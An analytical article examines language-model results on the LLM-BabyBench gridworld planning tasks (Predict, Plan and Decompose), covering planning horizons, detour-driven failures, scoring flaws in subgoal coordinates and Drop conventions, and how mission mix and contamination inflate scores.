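| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 96% | 50% | 73% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66% | 92% | 50% | 73% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 83% | 38% | 61% | 0% |

The differences between columns mostly reflect the number of actions, since mazes and instructions with several clauses take longer to complete. The last column covers only 14 missions, but every model succeeded less often as action sequences got longer. The correlation between sequence length and success ranged from −0.38 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to −0.76 for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-72B.

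A model can get the right answer by adding up the moves and ignoring the walls, doors and objects. The OmniBot moves forward only when the next cell is free, so every "forward" in its list succeeds.

In the red-ball mission, the agent starts at (1, 1) facing east, fetches a key and goes through a locked door to a ball. The 13-action plan moves the agent one cell south and four cells east, and its turns cancel out, so the agent finishes at (5, 2) facing east. A model could work out this final position and direction without knowing that the door exists. In nine-room missions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90% with a locked door and 87% without one, which fits this explanation.

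A tester could check a model's knowledge of the layout by removing an action from the list so that some later moves fail. Without the "toggle" that opens the door, the agent in the red-ball mission would stop at (3, 2), but a model that only added up the moves would still answer (5, 2). Comparing scores on the original and altered lists would show how much a model uses the description of the grid.

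Predict is still useful in its current form, because a model that can't keep track of the agent will struggle to write a long plan. The best models passed this test on most missions, so if they fail on Plan, the cause is probably something other than losing track of the agent.

### Plan: finding a way to the red ball

For the Plan task, Malek and colleagues built new missions from GoToRedBallGrey, the level with one red ball among grey objects. Each mission takes place in a single room with no doors or keys, and the agent only has to reach the ball. In their example, the agent stands at (5, 3) facing south and the ball is at (5, 1), so the agent can reach it by turning left twice and going forward once.

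The rooms range from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 cells, including walls, and contain 4 to 180 objects that can block the way. The model doesn't have to find the shortest route.

| | 8 by 8 | 16 by 16 | 24 by 24 | 32 by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obstacles** | 4–7 | 20–60 | 60–120 | 120–180 |
| **Average length of the OmniBot's solution** | 6.6 | 13.6 | 18.6 | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.6% | 78.8% | 69.6% | 60.8% |
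| Kimi-K2.5 | 89.2% | 77.9% | 70.8% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1% | 71.7% | 64.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.7% | 27.5% | 24.6% | 22.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.4% | 16.7% | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.9% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-5.4 was much more reliable at following a route than at finding one. It scored 99% on Predict's one-room missions but only 52% on Plan's smallest grids, where the average solution takes about seven actions.

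The planning horizon is the solution length at which a model's success on a single attempt falls to 50%. It is about 30 actions for Kimi-K2.5, 25 for Claude Opus 4.6, 23 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9 for GPT-5.4. Because the models were tested with different reasoning settings, these figures do not measure the most they can do.

Another reason Kimi-K2.5's horizon may be an underestimate is that Malek and his co-authors counted attempts that never returned an answer as failures. On the largest grids, this happened in 28 of 240 attempts. Excluding them raises the success rate there from 62% to 70%.

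### Is it the length, the grid or the obstacles?

Larger grids have more obstacles, longer solutions and longer prompts, so the table above can't show which of these makes them harder. Two further comparisons help separate these factors.

The first analysis keeps the grid size fixed and divides the missions into thirds by solution length. On the 16 by 16 grids, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 100% of the missions in the shortest third, 86% in the middle third and 41% in the longest. On the 32 by 32 grids, the figures were 88%, 64% and 25%. Something other than grid size must therefore account for much of the fall in success rate.

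The second comparison keeps the number of obstacles fixed and changes the grid size. With 120 obstacles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 48.3% of missions on 24 by 24 grids and 80.0% on 32 by 32 grids. With 60 obstacles, Kimi-K2.5 solved 61.7% on 16 by 16 grids and 83.3% on 24 by 24 grids. The prompts list almost the same number of objects in each pair, so neither a longer prompt nor a larger grid explains the failures.

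Each of these percentages comes from only 20 missions, so a single comparison would be weak evidence. But Kimi-K2.5 and both Claude models scored 20 to 32 points higher on the larger grid, whether there were 60 obstacles or 120.

Malek and his co-authors conclude that solution length explains both comparisons. But a solution can be long either because the ball is far away or because obstacles force the agent to take a detour to a ball that is fairly close. Spreading the same obstacles over a larger room should reduce the need for detours, so detours could explain the second comparison at least as well as length does.

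### L-shaped routes

The Claude models write out some of their working, which shows how they look for a route. In one reply, the agent is at (4, 4) and needs to go 11 cells east and 14 cells south. Claude's method has four steps:

1. It works out how far away the target is in each direction.
2. It proposes an L-shaped route, with one straight run east and one south.
3. It goes through the list of objects to see whether any of them lies on that route.
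4. If one does, it shifts part of the route by a row or column or more and checks again. It accepts the first route that seems clear.

In this reply, a ball at (15, 9) blocks the path south along column 15. Claude tries column 12, finds it clear and reaches the target.

This method explains why Claude Opus 4.6's successful plans stayed close to the OmniBot's in length even as its success rate fell from 99.6% on the smallest grids to 60.8% on the largest. On average, the OmniBot's plan was 96% as long as Claude's on the smallest grids and 93% as long on the largest. A clear L-shaped route is nearly the shortest one. The model usually fails when no simple route is clear, and failed plans don't count towards the average length.

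Malek and colleagues also examined how success varies with the detour each mission requires, which is the number of actions the OmniBot takes beyond the minimum for an empty room. They count a detour of up to three actions as nearly direct.

| Detour (actions) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 99% | 96% | 88% | 53% |
| 4–8 | 69% | 56% | 69% | 10% |
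| 9–16 | 17% | 18% | 39% | 6% |
| 17 or more | 5% | 5% | 29% | 0% |

Nearly direct routes solve 79% of missions on the smallest grids but only 32% on the largest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61% of missions on the largest grids, so almost half of its successes there must have involved longer detours. The model can evidently find more than simple L-shaped routes, probably because it gets around some obstacles by shifting a route several times.

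Unlike the solver's breadth-first search, the method keeps no record of the routes it has already ruled out. In one failed reply, Claude finds row 14 blocked, tries rows 13 and 15, finds those blocked too and goes back to row 14. It then settles on a route without checking the rest of it.

More checking didn't lead to more success. On the largest grids, Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "block" an average of 7.9 times in failed replies and 2.5 times in successful ones. Harder missions give a model more obstacles to mention, so this difference doesn't mean that checking is harmful. Malek and his co-authors predict that giving models a record of rejected routes would help and that telling them to check more carefully would not, but they haven't tested either prediction.

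The evidence for this method is fairly thin. The researchers read one reply in full and used a language model to help check other replies, and word counts are a crude measure of reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 returned little text besides its answers, so its method is unknown.

Kimi-K2.5's mistakes are still visible in its plans. On one 32 by 32 grid, the OmniBot needed 20 actions to reach the target ball, and Kimi-K2.5 wrote a plan with 23. The first 12 worked, but the 13th was blocked by a grey ball whose position was in the prompt. The plan repeated "forward" eight more times against the same grey ball, and the agent finished eight cells from the target.

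### Does each action carry the same risk?

Earlier examples assumed that a model gets each action right 98% of the time, however long the plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the mathematics of this assumption. If p is the chance of getting one action right, and a single mistake ruins the plan, then

chance of success with t actions = p^t, and planning horizon = ln 0.5 / ln p.

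A horizon of 25 actions gives p = 0.5^(1/25) = 0.973, or an error rate of 2.7% per action. The predictions below test whether this rate fits Claude Opus 4.6's results. They are new calculations, not results reported by Malek and his co-authors. The last column gives the error rate that would produce each observed success rate.

| Typical solution length | Predicted success | Observed success | Implied error per action |
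|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 82% | 99.7% | 0.04% |
| 13 | 70% | 92.9% | 0.6% |
| 18 | 61% | 76.9% | 1.4% |
| 25.5 | 49% | 48.1% | 2.8% |
| 37 | 36% | 22.2% | 4.0% |

A constant error rate doesn't fit the results, because Claude did much better than predicted on short solutions and worse on the longest. The 0.04% estimate is imprecise because it rests on very few failures, but the error rate clearly rises with solution length. If the rate had been 0.04% at every length, Claude would have solved about 98% of the longest missions.

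For Kimi-K2.5, the same calculation by grid size, with a horizon of 30, gives a different picture:

| Grid | Average solution length | Predicted success | Observed success | Implied error per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 6.6 | 86% | 89.2% | 1.7% |
| 16 by 16 | 13.6 | 73% | 77.9% | 1.8% |
| 24 by 24 | 18.6 | 65% | 70.8% | 1.8% |
| 32 by 32 | 24.4 | 57% | 61.7% | 2.0% |

The implied error rate barely changes, but each grid size mixes short and long solutions, which can hide an increase. When results are grouped by grid size, even Claude Opus 4.6's implied rate is nearly flat across the three larger grids, at 1.7% to 2.0%, although it is only 0.06% on the smallest.

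Kimi-K2.5's error rate per step probably rises somewhat as solutions get longer. It solved 80% of the 24 by 24 grids in the middle third by solution length and 43% of those in the longest third. A constant error rate would produce that drop only if solutions in the longest third were almost four times as long as those in the middle third, which is unlikely in rooms of that size.

The two models differ more clearly over repeated attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 39% of its attempts on the largest grids. If every mission there had been equally hard, it would have failed all three attempts on about 6% of them (0.39³), but it did so on 28%. Kimi-K2.5 failed 38% of its attempts, so the same calculation also gives about 6%, and it failed all three on 8%. Claude's failures therefore cluster on particular missions, while Kimi-K2.5's are closer to random. Across all grid sizes, Kimi-K2.5 solved 95%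 of missions at least once in three attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86%.

### Why longer plans fail more often

One explanation for Claude's rising error rate is that long solutions more often need detours, which Claude handles badly because it plans L-shaped routes. The other is that a model gets less accurate as it writes more actions, even along an easy route.

Sinha and colleagues found the second effect in a task that requires no planning. The model received a list of words, each paired with a number, then one word per turn, and had to keep a running total of the numbers. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on each new turn also fell as the task went on, partly because the model was more likely to make a mistake when its earlier mistakes were in the conversation. Earlier mistakes didn't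 have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, and some of these models could carry out hundreds of steps in a single reply.

The evidence favours detours as the explanation for Claude Opus 4.6's Plan failures. The model scored 88% on Predict's nine-room missions, about half of which probably took the OmniBot more than 20 actions, so it could usually keep track of the agent over that many steps. It also solved 99% of the Plan missions with nearly direct routes. About 26 of these were on the largest grids, and even if all the failures had been on those grids, it would have solved roughly nine out of ten missions there.

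This isn't conclusive, because a direct route is more likely to be clear when the ball is close, so the nearly direct missions may also be short. Malek and his co-authors note that separating the two effects would require comparing missions with different detours but the same solution length. A tester could also give the model a clear route as a list of cells and ask only for the actions. If long plans still failed, the problem would be in carrying out the route.

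A third possibility is a sharp limit on how much a model can keep track of. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) reports such a limit for smaller models that acted one step at a time. In its object-moving puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had 5 rooms, containers and items to track, and always failed when it had 20 or more. Near the limit, the model's record of the world usually became wrong about two steps before it tried an impossible action.

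A simple limit on the number of objects would not produce Claude Opus 4.6's results on Plan. Its success rate fell gradually, from 93% at about 13 actions to 22% at about 37, and it did better on a larger grid with the same number of obstacles.

### Newer models and shorter commitments

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer models, using mazes built on MiniGrid. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 saw pictures of the whole maze and chose one action at a time, and the prompt didn't explain what keys or switches do. The two models solved the maze in 18 of their 100 combined attempts.

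Most of the two models' failures had little to do with finding a route. Neither solved any of the 35 mazes in which a switch opens a gate, but they succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts at the other 15. Three older models succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts, none with a solution longer than 45 actions. The two newer models' success depended far less on solution length.

The study also measured how much worse models do when they commit to a whole plan. In preliminary tests on 15 other mazes, where the prompt included a text description as well as a picture, the three older models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when they chose one action per turn. They succeeded in 20 when they planned several steps per turn and 11 when they wrote the full list of actions in one reply. LLM-BabyBench always requires the full list, so its horizons probably underestimate how far the same models could get with feedback. The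 study reports results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only with feedback, so it can't show how long a route either could plan in a single reply.

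## Testing whether a model can write a complete list of subgoals

Subgoals are harder to grade than primitive actions. MiniGrid can run "turn left" directly, but it can't run "go next to the blue key" until another program works out the steps. Two good lists can also differ in wording, length and order. Testers either compare the text of the model's list with a reference list or have a solver carry out the model's list.

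### Comparing words with a reference list

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, compared words. They wrote reference lists by hand for 20 MiniGrid tasks, with about 3.6 subgoals each on average. Then they asked Qwen-2.5 14B, a fairly small open-weight model, to plan each task in at most 12 short English commands. Their program marked each plan in four steps:

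1. It took a subgoal from the reference list and removed common words, such as "the", and words of fewer than three letters.
2. It counted the subgoal as matched if at least half of the remaining words appeared in one of the model's subgoals.
3. It calculated coverage, the share of reference subgoals that the model's plan matched in the right order.
4. It counted the model's subgoals that matched nothing as extraneous.

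Coverage averaged 54.8%. Qwen's plans averaged 8.0 subgoals, more than twice as many as the reference lists, and 5.3 of the 8 matched nothing.

It is hard to know what to make of the 54.8%, because the rule makes mistakes in both directions. Here are four invented cases:

| Reference subgoal | Model's subgoal | Words in common | Verdict | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the blue key | pick up the red key | 2 of 3 | match | it is the wrong key |
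| pick up the blue key | grab the key | 1 of 3 | no match | it is correct if there is only one key |
| open the blue door | close the blue door | 2 of 3 | match | it is the opposite action |
| open the blue door | unlock the door | 1 of 3 | no match | it is correct if there is only one door |

The extraneous subgoals are just as ambiguous. Many of Qwen's were small movements such as "Turn left to face the wall". Some of those turns may have been pointless and others necessary, but all are extraneous under the rule because the reference lists contain only larger steps.

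Word matching also doesn't check whether the plan works. If the reference plan omits a necessary step, such as putting down a key before picking up a ball, a model's plan that omits the same step would get full marks.

Hounwanou and colleagues met a similar problem in a follow-up run on the key-and-door task DoorKey. A neural network chose the actions, and its input included the current subgoal from Qwen's plan. A program was supposed to move on to the next subgoal when events in the world matched keywords such as "unlock the door", but Qwen had used other words, so the program never moved past the first subgoal in three runs of 30,000 steps each. The network completed 9.3% of its missions with Qwen's plan and 28.1% without it. The difference may be due to chance, and both versions had far too little training to learn the task, but a plan that never moved past its first subgoal is very unlikely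 to have helped.

### Running the list in a solver

Malek and colleagues avoid the wording problem in LLM-BabyBench's Decompose task by limiting the model to four kinds of subgoal: GoNextTo, which takes a pair of coordinates, and Open, Pickup and Drop, which take none. The OmniBot, the full-view solver that can fill gaps in a plan, then runs the list. The program records whether the mission succeeded and the number of subgoals the OmniBot had to add (N).

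Three scores come from these two records:

- The Comprehension Rate is the share of missions completed with any amount of help.
- The Precision Rate is the share completed with no help, so N must be 0.
- The Assistance Curve Integral (ACI) gives credit for lists in between.

ACI also uses M, the number of subgoals the OmniBot adds when it starts from its own direct translation of the instruction. If the mission succeeds and M is above 0,

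ACI = max(0, (M − N) / M).

A failed mission scores 0. A successful one scores 1 if M is 0, because there was no work for the model to save.

The name comes from the graph a tester would get by letting the OmniBot add at most k subgoals, raising k from 0 to M, and plotting whether the list succeeds. A list that needs N additions fails while k is below N and succeeds from there on. The area under that step is M − N, and dividing by M gives a score between 0 and 1.

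In the red-ball mission, where the ball lies behind a locked door, the OmniBot adds six subgoals to its translation of "pick up the red ball", so M is 6. Three possible lists would score as follows:

| Model's list | N | Completed with help | Completed without help | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoNextTo ball, Pickup | 6 | yes | no | 0 |
| GoNextTo key, Pickup, GoNextTo door, Open, GoNextTo ball, Pickup | 2 | yes | no | 0.67 |
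| The same, with GoNextTo free cell and Drop after the door | 0 | yes | yes | 1 |

For example, the OmniBot completed the BossLevel mission with seed 67 after adding 11 subgoals to GPT-5.4's list, compared with 20 when it started from its own translation. The list therefore counts as a success for Comprehension and a failure for Precision. Its ACI is (20 − 11) / 20 = 0.45, meaning that the list reduced the number of subgoals the bot had to add by 45%.

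ACI gives every added subgoal the same weight, even when several result from one oversight. If a list doesn't account for a lock, for example, the OmniBot may have to add subgoals for going to the key, picking it up and dropping it. None of the three scores penalises useless subgoals. A list can count as precise even if it sends the agent to look at three irrelevant boxes on its way to the ball.

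### Six subgoals or twenty-two

The gap between Comprehension and Precision can be very wide. On the BossLevel mission with seed 81 (open a green door, then put a yellow ball next to the red box), six subgoals are enough with the OmniBot's help, but the list that Malek and colleagues give for doing without it has 22:

| Part of the list | Subgoals | In the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Open a grey door | 2 | no |
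| Open a green door | 2 | **yes** |
| Pick up the yellow ball | 2 | **yes** |
| Open a blue, a purple and a green door | 6 | no |
| Put the ball down | 2 | no |
| Fetch a blue key and open a blue door | 4 | no |
| Pick the ball up again | 2 | no |
| Put the ball by the red box | 2 | **yes** |

Even this list seems to lack a Drop for the key. The instruction accounts for only six of the 22 subgoals, and for only one of the six doors the agent must open. A model that wrote just those six subgoals would get full credit for Comprehension, none for Precision, and an ACI of 0.

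To succeed with help, therefore, the model only has to turn a sentence of Baby Language into subgoals and look up some coordinates. Malek and his co-authors interpret the Comprehension Rate as a measure of whether the model understood the instruction, and don't claim that it shows reasoning about the layout.

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models that make decisions in simulated environments, also scores subgoals by running them. The *Subgoal Decomposition* page of the Embodied Agent Eval documentation describes a program that turns a subgoal list into every action sequence it could stand for and runs them all. If every sequence fails, the program keeps the one with the fewest errors and records the types of error, such as trying to open something that doesn't open. It also measures what share of the goal the plan achieved.

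Partial credit of this kind would be useful on BossLevel because a model that opened the green door but left the ball in the wrong place would get some credit. LLM-BabyBench gives that model 0, the same as a model that did nothing. But the OmniBot's additions show which steps were missing, which a count of errors may not.

### How seven models did

Malek and colleagues ran Decompose on 320 missions, with the same seven models and three attempts per mission as in their other tasks. Comprehension ranged from 76% to 89% and Precision from 36% to 72%. The figures for individual models below may be off by about a percentage point because they are recalculated from rounded shares of missions with three, two, one or no successes.

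| Model | Comprehension Rate | Precision Rate | Complete list in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 59% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85% | 72% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82% | 47% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 55% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76% | 36% | 45% |

A Precision Rate of 50% may not be evidence of much foresight. On 177 of the 320 missions, a direct translation of the instruction is a complete list of subgoals. A program that only translated instructions, without checking for doors or keys, would therefore score 100% on Comprehension and 55% on Precision. Four of the seven models score below 55% on Precision, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 55%.

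Kimi-K2.5 clearly does more than translate. Its score of 72% corresponds to about 230 missions, so even if it got all 177 easy ones right, it must also have written complete lists for about 50 missions that required something the instruction didn't mention. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same calculation gives only about a dozen. The other models may have managed some of these missions too, but their overall scores don't prove it.

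Of the 69 missions on which the OmniBot adds three or more subgoals, 19 need at least ten. On those 19, Precision was zero for all seven models. None of the 399 attempts, 57 per model, produced a complete list.

Nineteen missions is a small sample. A model that could write a complete list for 15% of such missions would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing on all 19. The evidence is stronger because seven models had the same result, and the first version of LLM-BabyBench found the same pattern with older models in 2025. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Qwen model had a Precision above zero when the OmniBot needed seven to nine additions, and no model did when it needed ten or more.

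### Doors that the instruction doesn't name

The OmniBot's additions on the 19 longest missions show what the models left out. M averages 13.4 there.

| Model | Subgoals in its list (average) | Subgoals the OmniBot added (average) | First addition was an Open | At least one added Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 72% | 82% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 46% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 70% | 89% |
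| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.8 | 9.1 | 89% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.5 | 9.0 | 81% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.5 | 9.4 | 81% | 98% |

The first addition matters most because it shows where the model's list stopped being enough, which for six of the seven models was usually at a closed door.

On average across all seven models, the lists included 57% of the Pickups that these missions required, about 40% of the GoNextTos and Drops, and 23% of the Opens. A typical mission required more than four Opens, and the OmniBot had to add more than three of them. The models generally list Opens for the doors mentioned in the instruction and leave out the other doors on the route.

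A reply from the 2025 version shows how this happens. The mission was "go to the purple box after you open a grey door". The agent stood at (8, 18), in the middle room of the bottom row, and the box was at (17, 3), in the top right room. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found two grey doors, checked that neither was locked, chose the nearer one and wrote:

1. GoNextTo (7, 19)
2. Open
3. GoNextTo (17, 3)

Malek and his co-authors mark this list as a failure. To get from the middle room of the bottom row to the top right room, the agent has to pass through at least three doorways, and the list includes none of them. Claude compared two doors with some care because the instruction included grey doors, then treated the rest of the journey as a single step.

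Listing the doors was evidently possible, since Kimi-K2.5, one of the seven newer models given the same task, left no Open for the OmniBot to add in about half of its attempts on the longest missions. Omitting them could still be a reasonable way to plan. The OmniBot opens doors on its way to a target, so a model might take GoNextTo to include them, just as a person who says "go to the kitchen" doesn't list the doors. A clearer prompt might have led the other models to list them more often.

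A tester could add a sentence to the prompt saying that every closed door on the route needs its own Open subgoal. If Precision then rose sharply, the models could already find the doors but had misunderstood what a complete list was. If it didn't, they probably hadn't worked out the route.

### Which cell does GoNextTo mean?

The doors explain many of the Precision failures but not the Comprehension failures. For Comprehension, the model only has to translate the mission into subgoals, and the OmniBot opens any doors that the model forgot. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the strongest models on the Plan task but came sixth of seven on Comprehension. Its Comprehension Rate on "open" missions was 44%, even though it only had to find a door in a list, go to it and open it.

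The cause was that the coordinates in a GoNextTo subgoal can be read in two ways. In the red-ball mission, the blue door is at (4, 2) and the agent has to stand at (3, 2) to open it. LLM-BabyBench uses the object's own cell, so "GoNextTo (4, 2)" means "go and stand beside the thing at (4, 2)". A model that reads the coordinates as a destination would write "GoNextTo (3, 2)" instead. The OmniBot would then take (3, 2) as the thing to stand beside, so the agent would stop one cell away from it, facing an empty cell, and the Open that follows would have no door to act on.

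Malek and colleagues counted how often each model used each reading on the Open level, where each model made 60 attempts. They give completion rates under both readings for four of the models:

| Model | Gave the door's own cell | Success when it did | Gave a cell beside the door | Success when it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 93% | 55% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 98% | 18% | 0% |
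| Kimi-K2.5 | 84% | 94% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95% | 100% | 5% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 always gave the door's own cell and succeeded 96% of the time. The 67% for Llama 4 Scout comes from only three attempts.

Claude Opus 4.6 thus interpreted the missions about as accurately as the others, but in more than half of its attempts it gave a destination other than the door's own cell. If it had used the door's cell every time and kept its 93% success rate, it would have completed about 29 more attempts on this level. That would raise its Comprehension Rate over all 320 missions from about 79% to about 82%.

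Across all levels, among only the lists that used the object's own cell, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Comprehension Rate of the seven models at 89%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 86% and Kimi-K2.5 at 84%. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model may have used one reading more often on easier missions. But it shows that the original ranking is weak evidence of which model understands instructions best.

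### Why "put next to" missions fail

Models also failed on missions where the agent must put one object next to another. Malek and his co-authors don't explain why, but the same coordinates are probably a major cause.

Suppose the agent is carrying a ball and must put it next to a box at (5, 5). A model following the pattern for doors would write "GoNextTo (5, 5), Drop". The OmniBot would move the agent beside the box and turn it to face the box. "Drop" would then do nothing, because the box fills the cell ahead. The model should have named a free cell beside the box, such as (5, 4).

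The right coordinates are therefore the object's own cell if the next subgoal is Open or Pickup, but an empty cell if it is Drop. The OmniBot completes every "put" mission, so its own translation must handle this difference. A model that has learned from the rest of the task to give the object's own cell would give the wrong coordinates before Drop.

The results fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on "put next to" missions and also gave adjacent cells most often, 41% of the time across all levels. Its lists with adjacent cells succeeded 50% of the time overall but only 6% of the time on the Open level, where an adjacent cell is always wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these success rates were 57% and 0%. An adjacent cell must therefore often have been right on some other missions.

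This is still an inference from overall percentages. Someone with the saved lists could check it by looking at the coordinates before each Drop in the failed "put" missions.

### The Drop that the OmniBot adds

Another fault is that the OmniBot's translation adds a Drop after every "pick up", so the agent immediately puts the object back in the cell it came from.

Malek and colleagues defend this with a SynthSeq mission, seed 166, which begins "pick up a grey ball and go to the ball in front of you". The agent starts at (4, 12), facing north, and the only ball in front of it is a grey one at (4, 10). If the OmniBot picks up that ball and keeps it, no ball is left on the grid for it to go to, and it fails.

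However, the Drop doesn't seem necessary for the mission at that point. "And" allows either order, so walking up to the grey ball already counts as going to the ball, and picking it up completes this half of the instruction. The Drop is there because the OmniBot keeps "GoNextTo ball" on its stack and would otherwise search for a ball that the agent is holding.

A model has no reason to guess this, because "pick up" doesn't normally mean "pick up and put down again". Farama Foundation's *Pickup*, which documents the level with only "pick up" instructions, also lists the drop action as unused.

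Leaving out the Drop makes no difference when the mission ends with the pickup, but it can make a large difference on longer instructions. Suppose the agent picks up a ball and must then go to a box in another room, with an obstacle in the doorway. The OmniBot adds three subgoals to clear the doorway if the agent has put the ball down, but eight if the agent is still holding it. The model's list could therefore be a good translation and still be worse than the OmniBot's.

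Some missing Drops are real mistakes, though, such as failing to put down a key before picking up a ball.

### Repairing the measure

The simplest way to fix the coordinates is to replace them with names, such as "GoNextTo blue door 1", and add a separate subgoal for putting one object next to another. If the tester wants to keep coordinates, the prompt should explain, with an example of each, that the model must give the object's own cell before Open or Pickup and the cell where the object should land before Drop. Telling the model only to always use the object's own cell would improve its results on "open" missions but worsen them on "put" missions.

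Some old results can be recovered. If a model wrote GoNextTo with an empty cell, followed by Open, and exactly one door touches that cell, the program can assume that door is the target. The tester can rerun the saved lists with this rule and publish both scores. If two doors or objects touch the cell, the program can't determine which one is the target, and the only fair solution is to run the model again with a clearer prompt.

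The tester can fix the Drop problem by changing the OmniBot's translation to include a Drop only when the agent needs its hands free. M depends on that translation, so the tester would have to recalculate M for every mission with a "pick up" clause. Alternatively, the tester can use the prompt to tell the model to put down everything it picks up unless the instruction requires otherwise. That keeps the scores comparable with earlier ones but tests the model on an arbitrary rule.

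It also helps to write a few correct lists by hand, in the exact format the model must use, and run them before testing any model. One such list for a "put next to" mission would probably have revealed the problem with the occupied cell.

These repairs would not change the main finding about doors. GPT-5.4 always gave the object's own cell, so the coordinates can't explain its results, and a missing Open is unrelated to the added Drop. On the 19 longest missions, the OmniBot had to add at least one Open in 96% of GPT-5.4's attempts. Even if every other fault were fixed, GPT-5.4's Precision on those missions could not exceed 4%, and Llama 4 Maverick's would be 0%.

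Kimi-K2.5's score of zero is weaker evidence that it can't write complete lists for these missions. About half of its attempts on them needed no added Open, but the OmniBot added a Pickup or a Drop in 72% of its attempts. Some of those additions may come from the Drop convention, so a fairer measure might credit Kimi-K2.5 with complete lists for a few of the longest missions. The same might be true of Claude Opus 4.6, since its lists were the longest of all and its coordinates spoiled many of them. Kimi-K2.5's 17-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on Precision is therefore not good evidence that it decomposes missions better.

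## Judging whether a score shows planning ability

A model can complete most of its BabyAI missions with very little planning, or fail most of them for reasons unrelated to planning. To judge planning ability from the success rate, a reader also has to know what the missions required and how the model failed.

### High scores without much planning

Most missions are short, and an average score does not show this. The table below gives Precision Rates from LLM-BabyBench, with rows grouping missions by the number of subgoals in the solution from the OmniBot, the full-view version of BabyAI's scripted solver. The Precision Rate is the share of missions that a model's list of subgoals completes without help from the OmniBot.

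| Subgoals needed | Missions | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 131 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 3–4 | 109 | 71% | 58% | 42% |
| 5–6 | 30 | 59% | 21% | 7% |
| 7–9 | 31 | 37% | 5% | 0% |
| 10 or more | 19 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All** | 320 | 72% | 60% | 52% |

Three quarters of the missions need four subgoals or fewer. If the five groups counted equally, Kimi-K2.5 would score 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 35% and GPT-5.4 28%. No single weighting is correct, but a benchmark's mix of short and long missions can change a score by 20 points or more.

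One-room levels also raise the average. They have no doors, so a model that restates the instruction as subgoals has usually written a complete plan. The seven models that Malek and colleagues tested had Precision Rates of 76% to 93% on the 120 one-room missions and 12% to 65% on the 200 nine-room missions.

Outside BabyAI, too, a high overall score can hide failure on the deepest tasks. In the crafting game TextCraft, where a task's depth is the number of layers in its recipe, the 7B model that Xi and colleagues trained scored 89% overall. It completed every task at depth 1, 72% at depth 3 and none at depth 4. These percentages are consistent with a test of 100 tasks with only three at depth 4, so failing all three would have lowered the overall score by only three points.

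Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for such inflated scores in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They divide planning into knowing the relevant steps and assembling them into a plan in which no step interferes with another. They argue that many papers credited models with planning based on tasks that required little assembling, because the tasks had a single subgoal or took place in environments where mistakes matter little. In BabyAI, steps typically conflict when the agent opens a door with a key and then can't pick up a ball because it is still holding the key. A mission without such conflicts mostly tests whether the model knows the steps.

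### Training data and fresh layouts

A model may also have seen the test, or something very like it, during training. MiniGrid's code, BabyAI's solver and recordings of that solver's runs are all public. Malek and colleagues have also published 24,000 LLM-BabyBench missions, including the ones in their tests, and warn that training on the OmniBot's published action sequences would contaminate those missions.

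Memorised answers are of little use on new seeds in large mazes, because each seed generates its own layout. This is the usual reply to concerns about memorisation, but it is weaker for published seeds, because a seed fixes the whole mission. Malek and colleagues used the same 20 seeds on every level, the prime numbers from 2 to 71, so anyone can look up those missions.

Fresh seeds also add little variety on the smallest levels. GoToObj places the agent and one object in a room of 36 cells. The agent can face four directions, and the object can be any of three types and six colours, so there are at most 36 × 35 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 90,720 missions. The original BabyAI paper used a million solver recordings for training, which would cover nearly all of these missions.

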